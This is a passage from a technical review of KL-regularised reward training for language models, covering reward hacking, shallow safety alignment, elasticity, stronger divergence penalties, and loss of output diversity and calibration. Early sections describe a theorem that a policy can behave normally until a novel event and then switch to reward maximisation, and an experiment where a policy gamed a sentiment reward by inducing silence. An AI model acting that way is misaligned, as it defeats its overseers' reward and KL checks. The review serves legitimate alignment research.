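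Their main theorem explains why a good predictor would leave such openings. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns prior weight to every computable policy, halving the weight for each extra bit in the policy's program. For any program that predicts the trusted agent well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises the reward. No training data can distinguish the two, so the predictor must give weight to both. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. A policy can then wait for the new event and switch to maximising the reward, and its KL divergence from the predictor will be at most 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

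More data barely helps. It rules out switches at events that have already occurred, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Twenty bits is a low estimate for such a policy, because the description must include the reward, the event and a procedure for finding good actions. If that took 100 bytes, the switch would require up to 555 nats, far beyond any plausible allowance for one response. But the theorem concerns the total over the agent's lifetime, and an allowance of 5 nats per response adds up to 555 nats after 111 responses.

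The danger also depends on the reward being wrong so that only harmful behaviour comes close to the maximum, and on the policy being capable enough to find that behaviour. Under those conditions, other measures of distance can do worse than KL. A limit on total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, allows the policy to move probability exclusively to reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A limit on KL at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

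In one experiment, a policy played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference. A small sentiment model rewarded the policy for how positive the student's replies were, and the policy had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns, since the base model readily continued the silence once it had begun. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the plain base model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% of those with the 10-nat policy.

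A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in even that small a share of real conversations, so the policy was probably further from real text than from the reference model. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total KL as well as the average per token.

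The experiment supports part of the theory, namely that a policy can diverge from the reference once to enter a simple pattern and then follow it with little further divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. Base models also tend to continue any repeated pattern, so the result may be due more to that tendency than to an ideal predictor's uncertainty about new situations.

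*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite failure in robot control. Reference policies fitted to expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood became falsely certain away from those demonstrations, with their predicted spread of actions collapsing towards zero. The gradient of the penalty grows with the inverse square of that spread, so a tenfold collapse makes the pull towards the reference policy's actions, which are often poor in those states, a hundred times stronger. Training became slow and unstable. Using reference policies that grow less certain in unfamiliar states solved the problem. Real networks can therefore be too certain in new situations as well as too uncertain, and which error a language model makes is an empirical question.

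Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted agent and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 1 and 0, the reference gives them 0.9 and 0. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of asking a person for help. If the set includes the true description of the trusted agent, the reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted agent does, so a policy within b nats of the reference is also within b nats of the trusted agent.

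Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a language model. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where failure could be catastrophic, because it might miss a relevant hypothesis. The approach also needs people to answer requests for help, though less often over time, and it could limit how far a policy surpasses the people it learned from. Cohen and colleagues say the main weakness of their negative result is that it relies on an ideal predictor, but they argue that a problem affecting perfectly careful reasoning should worry anyone building increasingly careful systems.

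### How deep the change goes

The total KL divergence over a response doesn't show which tokens account for it. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between aligned and base models at each position of harmful answers and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later, for both Llama 2 and Gemma. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The opening of an answer largely determines the rest, as in the earlier example of "Sure" and "Sorry". Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answer with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal's wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so alignment only needed to make it more likely to start with one.

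Making a model always refuse a request can require only a small change, as measured by the KL penalty. If the base model refuses 31.4% of the time, the closest policy that always refuses is only 1.16 nats away, and nearly all of that divergence can come from the opening words. The later tokens of a harmful answer then add little to the penalty, because the policy almost never reaches them.

The exact optimum of the objective would not be shallow in this way, because it reweights the continuations after every possible opening. After a harmful opening, it would favour switching to a refusal wherever that earns more reward. Training falls short of this optimum because it rarely includes harmful openings. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that has learned to refuse at once seldom produces a harmful opening that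 training could correct.

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The fine-tuned model diverged more from the base model later in its answers and recovered from harmful openings far more often, so in this case moving further from the base model made the aligned model safer. Its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

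Later work suggests that how far into a response safety training takes effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested three models and found that, at positions 20 to 100, the average suppression of unsafe tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training, on its measure. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals of harmfulness become clearer further into a harmful response, if researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the signals there. The network can therefore distinguish harmful content at depths where its output doesn't reflect this.

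Shallow changes may also be easy to undo by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on an ordinary dataset for summarising conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong constraint keeping the first five tokens near the aligned model, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma's rate barely changed with or without the constraint. Staying near a reference can protect behaviour well if the reference is already aligned and the constraint applies to the tokens that determine the behaviour.

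Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general reason for such losses. They claim that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretraining distribution under further training, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. Further training on a small new dataset worsens its compression of each older dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 1,000 times faster than the fit to the corpus.

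To test this, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 desirable examples, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 undesirable ones. Models that had seen more desirable examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline levelled off after an initial drop, which was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in versions of the small TinyLlama model with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

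A model that starts higher has further to fall, but this doesn't explain why it should end up lower. However, the second round of training directly taught the model to produce undesirable text, so the experiment cannot fully distinguish a return to pretraining from fast learning of the new examples. The theorem assumes a particular statistical form for the data and describes training on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. Ji and colleagues also did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to single examples and finds that those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the new targets, contribute most to the reversion. If so, developers can reduce the reversion by choosing fine-tuning data carefully.

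### Stronger penalties, cautious rewards and fresh data

Since KL charges so little for rare behaviour, a natural reply is to charge more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[ (π/π_ref − 1)² ]

Up to constants, the chi-squared divergence averages the likelihood ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a behaviour appears in one in a million of the reference's responses but in 1% of the policy's. The KL is then 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is 50. If the policy instead always shows the behaviour on 1% of prompts and matches the reference on the rest, the KL averaged over prompts is 0.14 and the average chi-squared divergence is about 5,000.

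The likelihood ratio also has a direct connection to errors in the reward model. If C is its average over the policy's responses, then

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √( C · mean squared error on the reference's responses )

In the example with 1% of responses, C is about 101, so a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on the reference's responses could have an average error of 1.0 on the policy's. Keeping C small limits this error, but a small KL gives no comparable limit.

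Huang and colleagues penalize the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences, keeping the KL term so that the mathematics of DPO still works. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy raises any response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000. The only changes to DPO are replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clipping extreme values. They prove that the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the preference data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the network can represent the optimal policy.

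The stronger penalty limits rare outputs whether they are good or bad. A correct proof with a reference probability of one in a million could become at most about 11 times as likely, so the penalty would block the large gains on hard problems that reinforcement learning is meant to produce. It therefore suits training on a fixed set of human preferences better than training with a reliable automatic check. The penalty also doesn't correct a bad reference model.

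Reward-model ensembles make the reward more conservative instead. A developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and gives each response the lowest of their scores, or subtracts a penalty where the scores differ. This helps with errors that vary between the models. If all of them have learned to overrate long answers, the combined score will overrate long answers too.

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses addresses the problem more directly, because the reward model then learns about the text that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward increases by

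b · d · log k

In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single stage that ends at the peak of 20 nats reaches a true reward of 1.8, and four stages over the same distance would reach 4.3. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. It must fail for very short stages. New comparisons also cost money and take time to collect, and they cannot correct mistakes the labellers keep making, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

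## Why reward training narrows the range of answers

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than their base models, and their confidence is often a poorer guide to whether they are right. Researchers call the loss of variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse", where a mode is a kind of answer the model produces often. Much of this narrowing happens in training without a reverse KL penalty, although the penalty is often blamed for it.

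### How much variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider set of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

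| Version | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most in the first two versions, before any reward was used in training. Breadth of data seems to matter, since the Instruct model regained a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it improved less. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 93% for Think.

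On story prompts, Think's vocabulary became more varied while its stories grew more alike in meaning. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, reports that raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, and that the fixed markers in chat prompts also narrow the output. But fine-tuning need not reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring models closer to the data's level of variety whether they start above or below it.

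### Confidence and accuracy

A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. A plot in the GPT-4 report drew attention to the problem.

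One explanation is the difference in loss functions. Log loss is strictly proper, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, while DPO's loss only fits preferences between responses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared Mistral 7B with a fine-tuned version and one that had also gone through DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

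Right-or-wrong rewards have a similar effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and saw its average confidence rise from 0.88 to above 0.98. The model was already badly overconfident on the 2024 AIME and became somewhat more so, with its error from overconfidence alone rising from 0.312 to 0.362. They also prove that when an overconfident model tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration.

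Their remedy is to have the model state its confidence after its answer and to train the two with separate rewards. The reward for confidence depends partly on how many of the other answers in the group were right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reduced a DPO model's error from 0.195 to 0.024 with further fine-tuning. In one of its tests, training on calibration error alone brought the error close to zero but left the model at 25% accuracy, about the level of random guessing, so good calibration is not enough to make a model useful.

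### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

When a model is too simple to match its target, forward KL is mode-covering, because it penalises the model for missing answers that are likely under the target, and reverse KL is mode-seeking, because concentrating on one mode can lower it. This difference is the common explanation for lost variety. Suppose two good answers each have a target probability of 0.49 and a bad answer has 0.02.

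| Probabilities of good, bad and good answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

If only the first two policies are available, reverse KL favours the concentrated one and forward KL the even one. If the third is also available, both divergences favour it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result in simulations. When the policy was a single bell curve, reverse KL concentrated it on one peak and forward KL spread it across several, but a more flexible distribution recovered every peak under either divergence.

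In reinforcement learning, the penalty measures distance from the reference rather than from the distribution training aims at. A forward KL penalty leads to a different optimum, described earlier, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is generally not that of a forward KL to any fixed target. Switching to a forward KL penalty therefore doesn't make training mode-covering. The reward, the reference, β and the type of penalty together determine the target, and if that target is concentrated, perfect optimisation produces a narrow model.

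Olmo 3 points the same way. Its biggest losses came from fine-tuning, which lowers a forward KL, because the target itself was narrow.

### Two ways to specify a narrow target

At the optimum, equally rewarded responses keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, as the earlier example with five answers showed. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a rare right answer therefore stays rare. If one right answer has a reference probability of 0.30 and another has 0.003, the second remains a hundred times less likely than the first at every β. The same is true with a forward KL penalty.

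One experiment tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to reply with either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β, all runs but one settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. This is more narrowing than the formula for the optimum predicts unless the starting odds were already extreme, so the optimum probably doesn't fully explain it.

By the earlier formula for the odds, even a small difference in reward strongly favors the higher-scoring answer. A difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, at β = 0.01, and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, a common setting. A reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so even a meaningless difference between two equally good poems can remove one of them from the model's range of answers.

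Two responses with different rewards are equally likely at the optimum only if

r(b) − r(a) = β · log( π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) )

In one simulation, response a had a reward of 0.75 and b a reward of 1.0, but a was 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. Under the formula, the two become equally likely at β = 0.13, and the trained policy did switch from mostly producing a to mostly producing b as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would make b about ten billion times as likely as a. Both responses keep a meaningful probability only in a narrow range of β, and that range is different for every pair.

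### Raising the reward of rare answers

Their remedy, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards to satisfy this condition. In each batch, the program picks an anchor z, the response with the highest reference probability among those that score above a threshold. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

The reference probability of y now cancels in the formula for the optimum, so all good responses are equally likely. For the two right answers above, with β = 0.01, this requires raising the rarer one's reward only from 1 to 1.046.

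In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA gave both answers almost equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, where MARA averaged 4.1 distinct kinds of answer with a reverse KL penalty and 4.6 with a forward one, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the model before training. MARA also scored higher on a reward model that it had not trained against, but variety in meaning did not improve and stayed below the starting model's. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules at the lower of two score thresholds, but they were not more varied in structure.

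MARA gives the largest bonus to the responses that are least likely under the reference model, and a reward model is also least reliable on those responses. MARA is therefore safer to use with an accurate automatic check than with a reward model.

### Networks that cannot represent the optimum

Training with a small β can collapse onto a few correct answers if the network cannot represent the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on correct answers. Dymetman argues that the collapsed policy is easier to learn. To memorise one correct answer, the network only has to make each of that answer's tokens likely, whereas reproducing the right proportions among many answers requires coordinating the probabilities at every branching point.

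In a small example of this effect, responses consist of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and are correct if the first and last match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability falls on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 97% falls on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six correct responses that contain two different tokens.

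Here the mode-covering intuition does hold. The available policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL keeps far more variety, but only 39% of its answers are right. A developer with a limited network has to choose between variety and accuracy. Dymetman calls the collapse a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee, and cites two studies of language models in support. In one, which Dymetman co-wrote, objectives closer to forward KL gave more varied answers. In the other, alternatives to reverse KL improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

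Giving the policy full access to earlier tokens removed the limitation, but the policy sometimes still collapsed. With a small β, gradient ascent from the base model got stuck near a single answer. Starting from a solution for a moderate β largely avoided this, so the outcome depends on the path of training as well as the optimum.

### The pressure from maximising reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to maximizing the average reward. In the earlier example of training without a penalty, the more common of two right answers took nearly all the probability because gradient ascent changes each answer's score in proportion to its current probability. Each update widens that answer's lead, which makes the next update larger. This would explain why Qwen2.5-3B lost one of its two answers completely.

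With a KL penalty of any positive weight β, the exact optimum keeps the relative odds of equally rewarded answers the same as in the reference model. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable and that the penalty only opposes it. They have identified a pressure toward collapse during training, which the penalty may or may not be strong enough to counter.

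Their correction divides each response's reward by the fraction of responses in its group that have the same outcome. If 12 of 16 responses give answer A, 4 give B, and both answers have a reward of 1, the corrected reward is 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B, so the two answers have equal total weight. Without a KL penalty, the probability of each outcome then becomes proportional to its reward. The table shows the share of all valid answers that trained models found on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions.

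| Task | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on chat, but the tasks suit the method because a program can check whether two answers are the same. Two essays are almost never identical, so a developer would first have to decide which ones count as the same outcome. The method also needs enough responses to estimate frequencies. With four responses per group, it found only 17.6% of the causal graphs.

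### Raters who prefer typical text

Human preferences can narrow the target even with perfect optimisation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters like familiar text, and write the learned reward as

r(y) = true quality + α · log π_ref(y)

They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still rated the response more typical of a base model as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5. Substituting this reward into the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57, two equally good responses with reference odds of 4 to 1 end up at about 9 to 1 when β = 1, and at about 11,000 to 1 when β = 0.1.

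Those figures only illustrate the mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from average log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the whole response. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the raters' taste more precisely but would not remove the bias. Raters' taste also cannot account for all the narrowing, because some of it happens before training on preferences. In tests on poems with the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3, the diversity score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% in fine-tuning, before that training began, and then to 10.8% after DPO.

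Changing the prompt recovers some of the lost variety. The user asks for five poems with their probabilities instead of one poem, a method Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling. After DPO, this method kept about two thirds of the Tülu base model's diversity, while ordinary prompts kept 24%. On other models, it raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

The stated probabilities in verbalized sampling may add little variety. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a request for a plain list scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Its lead over the list was larger for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

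### When narrowing helps and when it harms

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, so nearly all the narrowing there came from removing errors. About 60% of the loss remained in mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable formats. A developer also wants little variety in whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

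Narrowing does more harm when a program samples many answers. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was still well ahead, because it started at 93% rather than 56%. A fairer comparison used two models that both scored about 49% on algebra with one attempt. Voting added 15 points for the one with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other. On questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. Narrowing also makes such an error harder to spot, since repeated samples agree.

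The loss of variety is hardest to justify where people want different answers. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested values, although the measure can't show which viewpoints disappeared. On story prompts, judges preferred Think and Instruct to the base model more than 97% of the time, but 16 samples contained the equivalent of only 2.6 distinct stories instead of 6.9. This training therefore helps a reader who wants one good story but may not help a writer looking for ideas.

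Narrowing the range of answers may harm long reinforcement learning runs even when only accuracy matters. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy rise and then drop abruptly in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, one of which used a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the models losing alternative ways to solve a problem. Their method has another model suggest several approaches to each training problem and stops any one approach from dominating the updates. It beat the other recipes by up to 13.4 percentage points, though the suggestions also gave the model outside help during training.
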